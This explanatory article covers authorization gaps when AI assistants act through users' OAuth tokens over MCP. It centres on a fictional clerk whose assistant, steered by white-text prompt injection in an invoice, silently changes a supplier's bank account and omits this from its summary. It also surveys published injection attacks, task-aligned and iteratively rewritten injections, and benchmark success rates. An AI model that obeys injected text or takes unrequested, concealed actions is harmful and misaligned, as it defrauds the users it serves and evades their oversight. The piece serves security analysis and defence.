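# Authorization gaps and audit trails when language models act through users' OAuth tokens

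## How an assistant acts in a user's accounts

An AI assistant uses an OAuth access token to work in a person's mail, files or business applications. The token is a credential the person approved when connecting the assistant. The approval covers broad classes of operations, and the assistant chooses the individual actions later. If the assistant reads a document containing an attacker's instruction (indirect prompt injection), it may take an action the person never requested. The application accepts the action because the token is valid, and logs it under the person's name.

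Dana, a fictional accounts-payable clerk, uses such an assistant. She checks supplier invoices and prepares them for payment, and she has connected the assistant to her mail, her files and her company's accounting system. Her role in the accounting system lets her read invoices and edit supplier records, which include the bank account where the company pays each supplier. The assistant's token for that system permits the same two kinds of operation. On Friday 2 October 2026, Dana asks the assistant to summarise this week's supplier invoices.

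### From Dana's request to a tool call

A language model only produces text. It cannot open a network connection or log in to an account, so other software, called the host, runs the model and acts on what it writes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the host gives the model definitions of the available tools, the model writes a structured request to use one (a tool call), the host executes the call, and the result goes back to the model, where it may affect the next step. The paper defines a tool call as any such request that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something, which includes looking up an invoice as well as changing one.

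A tool server is a program that sits between the host and an application and offers the application's functions as tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to external systems, gives hosts and tool servers a common message format. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for the custom integration that each new data source had required. In July 2026, the company's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, though downloads don't measure users or working connections. Surapani and colleagues cite a survey of public MCP repositories that found 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions.

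Before Dana types anything, the host asks the accounting system's tool server for its list of tools. Each tool's definition, in the format of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), contains a unique name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which lists the tool's arguments and their types. The server returns definitions for `list_invoices`, `get_invoice` and `update_supplier`. A server may limit the list to tools that the caller's permissions cover, but Dana's cover all three. The host places the definitions and Dana's request in the model's context, which is the text that the model works from.

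The model then writes a call to `list_invoices` and fills in the dates. Leaving out some protocol fields, the message that the host sends looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "list_invoices",
    "arguments": { "from": "2026-09-28", "to": "2026-10-02" }
  }
}
```

The message contains no credential. The host keeps the access token and adds it to the HTTP request that carries the message, in a header named `Authorization`. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, every HTTP request from the host to a protected server must carry that header. The model supplies the tool name and the arguments, and normally it never needs to see the token. (Strictly, the holder is a part of the host that MCP terms a client, and the host runs one client for each tool server. A tool server on the user's own machine often works without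 OAuth and takes its credentials from the local environment.)

Before sending the message, the host can ask Dana to approve it. Model Context Protocol guidance recommends that a person always have the chance to deny a call, and that hosts ask for confirmation before sensitive operations, but neither is required. Dana found the prompts tiresome and switched them off for the accounting system.

The call goes to the tool server, which the accounting vendor runs in front of the application's own interface. OAuth calls this server the resource server, the service that holds the data and checks the token. Once the token has passed, the tool server turns the call into an ordinary web request, `GET /invoices` with the two dates, and returns the matching records as text. If the model had written a date in the wrong format, the server would have returned an error message, which the host should pass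 to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. The host adds the returned records to the model's context, alongside Dana's request and the tool definitions, and the model either writes another call or answers her.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and a tool server receives only the information it needs. The accounting system gets a tool name and two dates, but not the sentence Dana typed.

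If Dana had opened the accounting system in her browser and clicked "Invoices", she would have chosen the operation herself. With the assistant, Dana sets the task, the model chooses the operation, the host holds the credential and the accounting system receives the request. Surapani and colleagues see this separation as the source of the authorization problem, because older access controls were built on the assumption that the person whose authority was behind a request had also chosen to make it.

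### Consent, tokens and scopes

Before OAuth, an outside program that needed someone's data usually asked for the person's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems this caused. The program had to store the password, typically in clear text, and gained far more access than it needed. The owner could shut out one program only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. OAuth instead gives the program an access token, a separate credential with its own limits and lifetime. In Hardt's example, a printing service fetches a user's photos from a photo-sharing site without receiving her password.

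The 2012 standard remains in force. Its draft successor, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), keeps the same four roles. MCP's authorization rules build on an earlier version of that draft.

| OAuth role | Function | In Dana's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resource owner | Can grant access to the data | Dana, within the limits of her role |
| Client | Requests the data on the owner's behalf | The host |
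| Authorization server | Signs the owner in, obtains consent, issues tokens | The accounting vendor's sign-in service |
| Resource server | Holds the data and accepts requests that carry a valid token | The accounting system's interface, with the tool server as its front |

In OAuth, the model has no role of its own and is an internal detail of the client, like any other code that helps a program choose its next request.

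*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes how a desktop assistant gets access to a company file store to retrieve a board presentation. The assistant's first request carries no token, so the file store refuses it and tells the host, the application running the assistant, how to find the right authorization server. The host opens that server's page in the user's browser. The user signs in and approves the access there, so the password never passes through the host. The browser then returns to the host with a one-time code, which the host exchanges for an access token. To complete the exchange, the host must also reveal a secret whose hash it sent at the start, so a thief who intercepts only the code cannot use it.

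The token is a string of characters that may be a reference for the resource server to look up, or may contain the details of the grant in a signed form that the server can verify. MCP uses bearer tokens, which in their plain form work for anyone who holds them. That is a good reason to keep them out of the model's context and to make them short-lived. When an access token expires, the host can get a new one by presenting a refresh token, a second credential that goes only to the authorization server. Dana doesn't have to be present for this, so her one approval in August still works in October. Dissanayaka points out that an agent may be acting on such an approval hundreds of calls later, in ways that the person never pictured.

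The token represents what Dana approved as a list of scopes, labels that each name a class of operations. OAuth lets each authorization server define its own scopes, and the resource server enforces them. Dana's accounting token has two, `invoices.read` and `suppliers.write`. If the assistant tried to delete an invoice, the accounting system would reject the request with an error naming the missing scope, and the host could then send Dana back to the authorization server to approve that scope.

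A token also has an audience, the service that may accept it. The host names the intended server when it requests the token, and an MCP server must reject any token meant for a different server. The host therefore holds three access tokens for Dana, one each for mail, files and accounting, and the mail token does not work at the accounting system.

The audience rule also matters when the tool server and the application are separate services, such as when a company writes its own tool server in front of a vendor's interface. The tool server must not pass on the token it received from the host. It has to obtain another from the vendor's authorization server, as a client in its own right. The host then holds one token and the tool server holds the other, and the model still doesn't need either.

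### What the accounting system checks

Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorization determines whether that person, or a program acting for them, may do a particular thing. Dana authenticated in August, when she signed in on the authorization server's page with her password and a code from her phone. OAuth deals only with authorization, as Hardt and colleagues state, and leaves the choice of sign-in method to the authorization server.

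On 2 October the accounting system receives a token and checks that the right authorization server issued it, that it has not expired, that its audience is the accounting system, and that its scopes include `invoices.read`. It does not authenticate Dana again, but attributes the call to her because the token contains her user identifier. The sample code in *What is MCP authorization?* (2026), a guide from WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, makes the first three of these checks and then extracts the identifier and the scopes. A stolen token would pass the same checks, so passing them is only indirect evidence of who is at the keyboard.

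Security engineers divide this kind of check between a policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a call, and a policy enforcement point, which lets the call through or blocks it. In the older designs that Hardt and colleagues describe, each resource server evaluated the access policy on every call or asked a central policy server to do so. Under OAuth, the authorization server does much of this evaluation earlier, when it creates the token, and the resource server then only needs to validate the token. This saves work, and a large system does not have to keep its policies synchronised across many servers.

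A resource server may still apply its own rules. The one Dana uses looks up her role on each call, and would reject an edit to a supplier record if the company had revoked her permission to make such edits since August.

After a call succeeds, the accounting system adds an entry to its audit log, which records who did what and when so that auditors and security staff can check it later.

### The week's invoices

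The call to `list_invoices` returns three invoices: Halden Packaging for $4,200, Brook Street Couriers for $610 and Orrin Office Supply for $1,185. The list contains little beyond amounts and due dates, so the model writes a `get_invoice` call for each invoice number. The host executes these calls with the same token, and the accounting system repeats its checks each time.

Each result contains the text of the invoice the supplier sent, including line items, payment terms and, at the foot, the supplier's bank details. This text enters the model's context the same way the list did. After the last result, the model stops making calls and writes Dana a summary: three invoices arrived, totaling $5,995; Halden's is the largest and is due first, on 16 October; and the courier's includes a fuel surcharge.

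The audit log has four new entries under Dana's name, all for reads that her request required. The model could also have called `update_supplier` at any point, because the tool's definition was in its context, the `suppliers.write` scope covered it, and Dana's role allowed it. Nothing in her request or the invoices gave the model a reason to call it.

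## How a retrieved instruction becomes an action the user never requested

The assistant read three invoices for Dana, all written by people outside her company. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker places in such content, which a model reads as data while working on someone else's task. The attacker needs no account in the accounting system and no direct contact with the assistant, only a way to put text in something the assistant will read later, such as an invoice, email, shared file or calendar invitation. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, describes an adversary who controls content but no code. This attacker can only influence what the model writes and cannot alter the tools or the software around the model.

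### Instructions and data in one context

Conventional software can keep instructions and data apart. When the accounting system looks up a supplier by name, it can send the query and the name to the database separately, so the database treats the name as data even if it contains database commands. A language model has no equivalent separation, because everything in its context forms one sequence of text and the model computes its next output from all of it.

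The host labels the parts of the model's input, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight than tool results. But the labels are part of the same sequence as the text they mark, and their effect depends on that training. In the basic design, only the model's response determines whether a sentence in an invoice works as an instruction, because no other component checks it.

A blanket rule against acting on text in tool results would not work, because some of that text is useful. The model should act on a tool server's error message about a badly formed call. An invoice may include a request that the customer quote an order number, and a good summary would mention that request. The model has to sort useful directions from hostile ones, and the attacker can write hostile ones that look useful. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, found that GPT-5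 often took injected instructions for legitimate prerequisites of the task and carried them out alongside the requested work. GPT-5 still completed the user's task in 94.3% of all attacked runs.

Surapani and colleagues explain the problem with two maps of the same system. One shows who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other shows where content came from and where it can flow. An application like Dana's accounting system appears on both because it carries out actions and also supplies text that outsiders wrote. They class injection as a variant of the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority leads a program to misuse authority it holds for someone else. In this case, the program is the assistant, which holds Dana's authority.

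### The injected run

Suppose an attacker has broken into a mailbox at Halden Packaging, which is supplier 4471 in the accounting system. The attacker sends Dana's company that week's genuine invoice with one paragraph added in white type on a white background. The paragraph gives a new bank account for Halden and describes updating the supplier record as a step in processing the invoice. Dana would not see the paragraph, but the accounting system extracts the file's text regardless of colour. Everything else about Friday 2 October stays the same.

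The trace below omits the host's forwarding of the read calls, which works as before.

| No. | From | To | Content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Dana | Host | Request for a summary of this week's supplier invoices |
| 2 | Host | Model | The request and the definitions of the three tools |
| 3 | Model | Host | Call to `list_invoices` for 28 September to 2 October |
| 4 | Tool server | Host, then model | Three records with amounts and due dates |
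| 5 | Model | Host | Three calls to `get_invoice` |
| 6 | Tool server | Host, then model | The text of the three invoices, including the attacker's paragraph |
| 7 | Model | Host | Call to `update_supplier` for supplier 4471 |
| 8 | Host | Tool server | The same call, with Dana's access token in the HTTP header |
| 9 | Tool server | Host, then model | Confirmation of the new bank account |
| 10 | Model | Host, then Dana | Summary of three invoices totaling $5,995 |

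The call in message 8, again without some protocol fields, looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 5,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "update_supplier",
    "arguments": { "supplier_id": "4471", "bank_account": "0005559034" }
  }
}
```

The call has the right structure and names a real supplier. The new account number came from message 6, but no field in the call shows this. Because Dana's approval prompts are switched off, the host sends the call immediately, and the tool server accepts it.

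Dana then receives the summary she asked for, which doesn't mention supplier 4471's bank account. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) calls this a covert success, meaning that the injection worked and the assistant's final reply shows no trace of it. In its tests on four models, covert success depended on whether the agent returned to the user's task after carrying out the injected one. Dana's assistant did return to her task. Unless someone notices by 16 October, her company will pay $4,200 into the attacker's account.

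### Four failures that resemble it

*Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises Microsoft's distinction between direct prompt injection, where the user gives the assistant text written to make it ignore its rules, and indirect injection, where the hostile text is in a document, web page, email or message that the assistant processes. If Dana typed the instruction to change Halden's account herself, she would be using her own authority, and any dispute would be about whether she should have it. Microsoft's example of indirect injection also involves a finance employee, who asks for a summary of a web page without knowing that the end of the link contains hidden instructions, and gets a misleading summary. An injection can therefore do harm without any unrequested tool call, though a wrong summary does not change Dana's records.

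A thief with a stolen token can send requests directly to the application without using a model, as attackers did in 2025 with tokens taken from Salesloft's Drift chat product. In the injected run, the host sends Dana's token only to the accounting system's tool server, where it belongs, and the attacker never learns the token. Measures that keep tokens from leaking, or make a leaked one useless, therefore don't stop the injected call.

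A model can make a similar call by mistake, for example by confusing two supplier numbers or copying an account number into the wrong record. In an injected call, however, an attacker picks the value, and researchers can test for this by running the same task with and without the injection. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes such a test on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. In 20 runs without an injection, the agent never called an action tool with the attacker's chosen value. With the injection in the first tool result, it did so in 12 of 20 runs. The count fell to 4 when the injection was in the second result and 2 when it was in the third. With only 20 runs per condition, the margins of error are wide (39% to 78% for the first), but the comparison with zero is clear enough to rule out ordinary error as the main cause.

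An over-eager assistant can go beyond the request even when there is no attacker. Halden might really change banks and print the new details at the foot of its invoice, and the model might detect the mismatch and correct the supplier record without being asked. That call would differ from the injected one only in the account number. It would also bypass any check the company makes on new bank details, such as phoning the supplier. Mellafe Zuvic adds a rarer cause, in which someone tampers with the model before release so that a trigger phrase sets off a chosen action. He observes that all these causes lead to a proposed tool call, so a control at that point does not have to distinguish between them.

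### What counts as unrequested

An unrequested action is one that the user did not ask for and that their request does not require. Necessary sub-steps therefore don't count as unrequested. Dana never asked for a call to `get_invoice`, but the assistant had to read the invoices to summarise them.

Attackers target this half of the definition. The benchmark behind Mellafe Zuvic's figures compares a crude injection with a "task-aligned" one, which contains the same dangerous instruction but presents the action as required for the user's task. One model, glm-4.7, attempted the action in 28% of the crude trials and in all of the task-aligned ones. A test of need therefore can't rely on what the retrieved text claims. It has to use the request and how the application works to determine whether the task would fail without the step. An invoice summary is the same whether or not the supplier record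 changes, so the update isn't needed.

Vague requests make it harder to tell what the user authorized. If Dana had written "deal with these invoices", she might have meant recording them, scheduling payments, querying the fuel surcharge or all three. Cybersecurity Help reported a real product failing on a similar request in *New agentic browser attack lets emails trigger Google Drive wipe*. A user asks Comet, an AI browser with OAuth access to Gmail and Google Drive, to check their mail and complete recent organisation tasks. An attacker's email supplies a "task" that leads the agent to delete files. The user did ask the agent to act on what it found in the inbox, so it is hard to say that nothing in the request covered the deletion. The researchers nevertheless described the agent as going far beyond the explicit request, and that seems right, because a request to finish the user's own tasks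 doesn't cover tasks added by a stranger.

A workable reading of Dana's vague request covers the steps that a clerk in her company would ordinarily take with an invoice. That includes scheduling Halden's payment but not changing the account that receives it, since that would alter a standing record that affects every later payment too. Other cases will have no clear answer, because Dana herself may not have decided what she meant. The assistant can then only ask her, and if it acts without asking, a reviewer will struggle to tell afterwards whether she requested the action.

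In the last hard case, the user tells the assistant to follow a document. If Dana writes, "Update Halden's record as this letter asks," she adopts the letter's instruction as her own, and the update is a requested action even if the letter is a forgery. The forger has deceived Dana, and a check for unrequested actions would not stop the call. A separate rule requiring someone to verify new bank details would still catch it.

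However, her instruction covers only the change she read about in the letter. It does not cover text she could not see or instructions on unrelated matters. *LivePI* (2026), another benchmark, includes a borderline case in which the attack puts the malicious goal last in an otherwise normal checklist. A user who says "work through this checklist" has authorised the ordinary items. Whether she has authorised the last one depends on whether she read it and whether it belongs to the job, and the model can observe only whether it belongs to the job.

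### Three documented cases

Security companies have demonstrated the same path in working products. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, May 2025) described an attack on users of GitHub's official MCP server, which connects an assistant to the code repositories in a GitHub account. Anyone can open an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository. The researchers put an injection in one, then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The model read the account's private repositories and copied what it found into a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public one. Anyone could then read the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

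According to Invariant Labs, trusted tools that worked correctly had produced the leak, so the company did not consider it a flaw in the server's code and held that GitHub could not fix it with a server patch. It recommended restricting the agent to one repository per session and monitoring its calls. By default, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each call, but the researchers noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

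The second case concerns ChatGPT's connected apps, which let it read a user's Gmail, Google Drive and similar accounts. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, Zvika Babo describes an attack that begins with an email containing instructions for ChatGPT. When the user later asks ChatGPT to do anything with Gmail, it reads the inbox, follows the instructions and sends private data to the attacker through OpenAI's own servers. OpenAI had already barred ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses, so the email supplied ready-made addresses that could spell out the data. In another version, a file the user shared with ChatGPT wrote rules into its long-term memory, and ChatGPT then leaked data before each reply, even in new conversations. Radware reported the problem on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent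 account takeover*, Radware did not explain how the fix worked, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI fixed the general weakness or blocked only this method of extracting data.

In July 2026, Manifold Security published an attack on Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps, a service where companies store code and run automated builds. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) gives the steps:

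1. A contributor to one project opens a pull request with an injection in an HTML comment. The web page displays nothing there, but the server returns the comment to the assistant.
2. A reviewer with wider access asks the assistant to review the pull request.
3. The assistant starts an automated build in a different project, reads a confidential wiki page that the contributor cannot open, and posts it as a comment on the pull request.

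Manifold reproduced the attack with two coding agents, both running tools without asking for approval. It used a version of the server that relies on a personal access token, which a user creates by hand, instead of OAuth. The assistant still acted with the reviewer's permissions throughout, as it would with OAuth.

As a partial defence, two tools in the same Microsoft server already wrapped outside text in markers to help the model recognise it as data, but the tool that returned pull requests did not. The Hacker News found the gap still open in the source code on 21 July, with no fixed release. Microsoft called the behaviour a known class of AI risk and advised customers to review proposed changes before using an AI tool on them, but a reviewer who does so on the web page won't see the comment.

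The three companies all sell or develop protection for AI agents, which gives them a reason to overstate how serious or common the problem is. The evidence for the attacks themselves is stronger, because Invariant Labs published the full record of its agent's run and OpenAI's bug-report service reproduced Radware's attack. All three attacks were demonstrations, and The Hacker News knew of no use of the Azure DevOps technique outside Manifold's testing. There are signs of interest from real attackers, however. Microsoft (2026) described someone opening issues with hidden injections on a copy of a large open-source documentation project, where an AI bot could read files and create pull requests. Microsoft believes this person was testing which injections worked before using or disclosing them.

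Most of these attacks steal data, whereas Dana's attacker wants to change a record. The closest published product case may be one from January 2026, described in The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026). A calendar invitation with an injection in its description had no effect until the user asked Gemini about the day's meetings. Gemini gave a harmless answer, but it also created a calendar event the user hadn't requested. The event contained a summary of the user's private meetings, and the attacker could often read it. The flaw has since been fixed.

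### How often models attempt such calls

Demonstrations show that an attack can work but give little indication of how often it does. Much of the research measuring this follows the design of AgentDojo, a test environment released in 2024 by a team led from ETH Zurich. It simulates applications such as a mailbox and a bank, gives the model an ordinary task in one of them, and plants an attacker's goal in the content that the tools return. After the run, a program inspects the simulated application to check whether the model completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Testers can therefore see whether a defence that stops attacks also makes the assistant useless. *Will the User Ever Know?* builds on AgentDojo and is likewise limited to single requests. It acknowledges that in a longer conversation, a user might spot the attack later.

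The figures closest to Dana's situation come from Mellafe Zuvic's summary of a companion benchmark of 27 models. An attack counted as successful if the model made an unauthorised tool call or revealed a planted secret. Under task-aligned injections, the mean attack success rate was 0.603 for twelve cost-optimised models, the cheaper kind that a company might choose for high-volume work, and 0.189 for fifteen flagship models.

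Attempt rates varied widely around the averages. Among the cheaper models, gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air made the attempt every time, while the flagship gemini-3.1-pro-preview never did, and both groups had high outliers. In a separate replica of a payment assistant, gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air each attempted an unauthorised payout in 10 of 10 trials when the injection imitated the kind of business email fraud in Dana's example. The study is a single-author preprint that also proposes a product-like remedy. The division into cheap and flagship models is the author's own, and he gives no confidence interval for the difference between the two means.

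Other tests from 2026 arrive at lower rates, with different attacks and different definitions of success:

- In *INFUSE*, published in October, an AI judge counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, averaged across models. An automatic check found 15.4%, so about four percentage points depend on the method of judging alone.
- *LivePI* found that the channel matters. Email injections succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases, depending on the model, while injections in group chats succeeded against every model tested.
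- *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. The attacker's success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most robust model to 8.5% for the least. An attempt counted only if the model took the harmful action and also met a requirement to conceal it, which pushes the figures down. The contestants could see the whole conversation, which pushes them up.

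Attacks optimised for a single target succeed much more often. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes a program that writes emails to plant a false fact in an assistant's memory. The full attack, including the effect on a later conversation, succeeded in 87.5% of background runs against an agent on GPT-5.4 and 71.4% against one on Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, blunter email that asked the assistant to quietly save something mostly failed.

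None of these numbers is the chance that Dana's company loses money. An attempt rate is the share of trials in which the model writes the harmful call, given that the injection has already reached it. A breach requires more:

P(breach) = P(injection reaches the model) × P(model writes the call | it arrives) × P(call takes effect | model writes it)

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. Laboratory tests estimate the middle one. The MemGhost runs start with the email already in the inbox, so spam filters cannot stop it. In the 27-model sweep, the test software blocked all real effects, which sets the last factor to zero. In practice, that factor depends on approval prompts and on any checks between the model and the application. Dana had removed the prompts. Even after the record changes, a colleague may catch the new account before 16 October.

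But the formula describes only one injection. An assistant that reads invoices every week gives attackers many chances, so even a low success rate per attempt can add up to a substantial risk over a year.

### Will better training solve it?

There is a reasonable case that better training will make injected instructions much less likely to succeed. In the 27-model sweep, they succeeded far less often against flagship models than against cheaper ones, and never against one of the flagships. In the competition, attacks worked on the most robust model one-seventeenth as often as on the weakest, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* attributes robustness more to model family and training method than to raw capability. This suggests that developers can reduce the rate without a deeper change in how models handle text. Models may not need to be perfect, either. Human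 clerks sometimes change a supplier's bank details because of a forged letter, and companies live with that risk. Most attackers may go back to deceiving clerks if models become hard enough to fool.

A benchmark usually gives each injection a fixed number of attempts, but a real attacker can revise one that fails. *IterInject* (2026) tested such revision on four models, with 248 test cases for each. The original injections succeeded in 19 of the 992 cases. After automatic rewriting guided by the results, the total rose to 635, or 64%, and a successful attack took three attempts on average. A score of zero on a fixed set of injections is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who revises them.

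If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the competition's highest success rate, 8.5%, an attacker has about a 50% chance of at least one success after 8 attempts. At the lowest rate, 0.5%, reaching that chance takes about 140 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent. If one injection fails, a close copy will probably fail too, but an attacker who learns from failures may need fewer attempts than the formula gives.

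Retrying has drawbacks for the attacker. It requires some sign of what worked, and 140 strange invoices from Halden Packaging would attract attention. Attackers can avoid much of this by rehearsing elsewhere. MemGhost, trained against its developers' own copy of an assistant, could then write a finished email in one attempt, without feedback from the victim. The competition also suggests that rehearsal would help, since attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on 44% to 81% of other targets.

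Training can thus make attacks rarer and harder to carry out, but nobody has shown that it can rule them out. All 13 models in the competition failed at least some of the time. How much the remaining attacks matter depends on what the assistant can do. A one-in-200 chance of a misleading summary may be tolerable, but the same chance of redirecting a supplier's payments probably isn't. Mellafe Zuvic therefore assumes that some injections will succeed and asks what the software around the model does with the resulting call.

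## Why OAuth treats the action as authorised

The injected call reaches the accounting system as an ordinary HTTP request. Without some protocol fields, it looks like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.accounting.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOiJSUzI1NiIs...
Content-Type: application/json
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: update_supplier

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 5,
  "method": "tools/call",
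  "params": {
    "name": "update_supplier",
    "arguments": { "supplier_id": "4471", "bank_account": "0005559034" }
  }
}
```

The body is the model's call from the injected run, unchanged. The two `Mcp-` headers repeat the method and the tool name so that network equipment can route the request without reading the body. The protocol has required these headers since its revision of 28 July 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026).

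The string after `Bearer` is Dana's access token. The accounting vendor uses signed tokens, and the contents of this one decode to:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://signin.accounting.example",
  "sub": "dana-2087",
  "aud": "https://mcp.accounting.example/mcp",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "scope": "invoices.read suppliers.write",
  "iat": 1790931600,
  "exp": 1790935200
}
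```

The host obtained this token on the morning of 2 October, using the refresh token it had held since August. `iss` is the authorization server that issued the token, `sub` is Dana's user identifier, `aud` is the audience, and `client_id` identifies the host. The last two values are the times of issue and expiry in seconds since the start of 1970, here 09:00 and 10:00 UTC. The call arrives at 09:14, and the accounting system runs five checks:

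1. **Signature.** The system verifies the signature with the public key of its own sign-in service. The service did issue this token, and nobody has altered it since.
2. **Expiry.** The token has 46 minutes left.
3. **Audience.** `aud` matches the system's own address.
4. **Scope.** `update_supplier` requires `suppliers.write`, which the token includes.
5. **Dana's own permission.** The system looks up `dana-2087` and finds that her role still lets her edit supplier records.

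All five checks pass. Only the last two depend on the operation, and they use just the tool's name. The system also confirms that supplier 4471 exists and that the new account number has the right number of digits. All of these results would be the same whether the call contained a thief's account number or Halden's real one.

### From a valid token to an authorised call

The accounting system's acceptance of the call rests on an implied argument:

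1. A call is authorised if it carries a valid token that is meant for this server and includes the scope for the operation.
2. The call to `update_supplier` carries such a token.
3. Therefore, the call is authorised.

Dana's own permission adds a condition to the first two lines but doesn't change the argument's form. The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is true, so any mistake must be in the first premise.

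Whether the first premise is true depends on what "authorised" means. OAuth lets the owner of some data allow a program to perform a class of operations, and this call belongs to a class that Dana allowed, so in that sense the premise is true almost by definition. Dana's company, though, considers a change authorised only if Dana asked for it or her request requires it. In August she agreed that the assistant could edit supplier records, but she was not asking it to make this or any other particular edit.

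Dana's token permits more calls than Dana's request needs. The invoice summary needs one call to `list_invoices` and three to `get_invoice`. The token permits those four, every other read of an invoice, and every possible edit to every supplier record. The accounting system checks whether the token permits a call, so the injected update passes even though the request doesn't need it. The system can't check what the request needs because it never receives the request.

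This gap existed long before language models, but it rarely caused trouble with conventional software. The photo-printing service in Hardt's example can fetch any photo its token covers, but its code fetches only the photos a customer selects, whatever those photos show. A valid token is therefore decent evidence that the customer wanted the call. It is weaker evidence when a language model chooses the call based on text that strangers can write.

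Dana granted write access and switched off the approval prompts, so perhaps she left the choice of edits to the assistant, as an employer leaves decisions to a clerk and accepts the results. This defence of the first premise may be a fair way to decide who bears the loss, and the accounting vendor would have a reasonable case. But Dana gave the assistant that discretion to carry out her own tasks. A clerk who changes bank details because of a forged letter may bind the company even though the company didn't want the change.

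### What OAuth's safeguards stop

OAuth has gained many protections since 2012, and some of them seem like they should help. The table shows whether six of them would have helped in Dana's run. The entries for PKCE, audience binding and issuer validation draw on Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, which describes the attack each one addresses.

| Safeguard | What it stops | Does it stop the injected update? |
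| --- | --- | --- |
| PKCE, the secret that the host reveals when it exchanges the one-time code | A thief exchanging an intercepted code for a token | No. The host obtained its token properly. |
| Audience binding (RFC 8707) | Use of a token at the wrong service | No. The host sends the token to the right service. |
| Proof of possession (RFC 9449) | Use of a stolen token without the client's private key | No. The host has the key and signs the request. |
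| Issuer validation (RFC 9207) | A malicious authorization server obtaining a code or token that an honest one issued | No. The only authorization server involved is honest. |
| Rich authorization requests (RFC 9396) | Use of a token beyond the details that the user approved | Only if those details include the individual change. |
| MCP's step-up flow | Use of an operation whose scope the token lacks, until the user approves it | No. The token already has the scope. |

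The first four checks ensure that the right client presents the right token to the right server. Dana's run meets all of these conditions, so stricter checks would not help. Under RFC 9449 (DPoP), the client signs a small proof for each request that covers the HTTP method, the address and a hash of the token, but not the request body. Because MCP sends every tool call as a `POST` to the same address, the proofs for an invoice lookup and a bank-detail change would differ only in their timestamp and serial number.

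Rich authorization requests come closest to solving the problem. The client asks for approval of a structured description instead of a scope label, and the resource server can compare the later call with that description. The standard leaves each service to define its own types of description. The accounting vendor could define one for bank changes:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "supplier_bank_change",
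    "actions": ["update"],
    "supplier_id": "4471",
    "bank_account": "0005559034"
  }]
}
```

If the vendor required such a description for every bank account change, Dana would see an approval screen for Halden's new account while waiting for an invoice summary. She hadn't asked for any change, so she would have good reason to refuse. But the format doesn't guarantee this protection. The vendor could also define a type that permits all edits to supplier records and have Dana approve it once, in August, which would grant the same access as `suppliers.write`.

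The host would also have to fill in the description from the model's call, so the attacker's account number would appear there as an ordinary value. If Dana hasn't asked for a change, she only has to notice that the screen has appeared, but if she has asked for one, she has to compare the digits to see that the account number is wrong.

If Dana's token had contained only `invoices.read`, the injected call would have triggered the step-up flow, and she might well have found the request for another scope odd. But the approval screen would show the scope, not Halden's record or the new account. The approval would also last, because under the Model Context Protocol hosts request the earlier scopes together with the new one so that other operations keep the permissions they need. If Dana had already approved the scope for a good reason, the next injected call that used it would not trigger an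 approval screen.

### What MCP requires since July 2026

Model Context Protocol (2026) described the 28 July revision of the protocol as the largest since launch and promised closer alignment with existing OAuth systems. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, Tabata (2026) counts six refinements to authorization. In his view, they make existing trust relationships more explicit and introduce no fundamentally new concepts.

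The specification distinguishes firm requirements (MUST) from recommendations (SHOULD). For software that follows its authorization rules, the main requirements on tokens and clients are these:

- Tokens remain subject to the audience rule. This requirement and the next one predate the revision.
- The client must use PKCE, and must stop if the authorization server does not advertise support for it.
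- If the sign-in response contains an issuer, the client must compare it with the one it recorded before sending the user to sign in. Authorization servers should include the issuer, and a later revision will probably require it.
- The client must store its credentials separately for each authorization server, never use them with another, and register again if the server changes.

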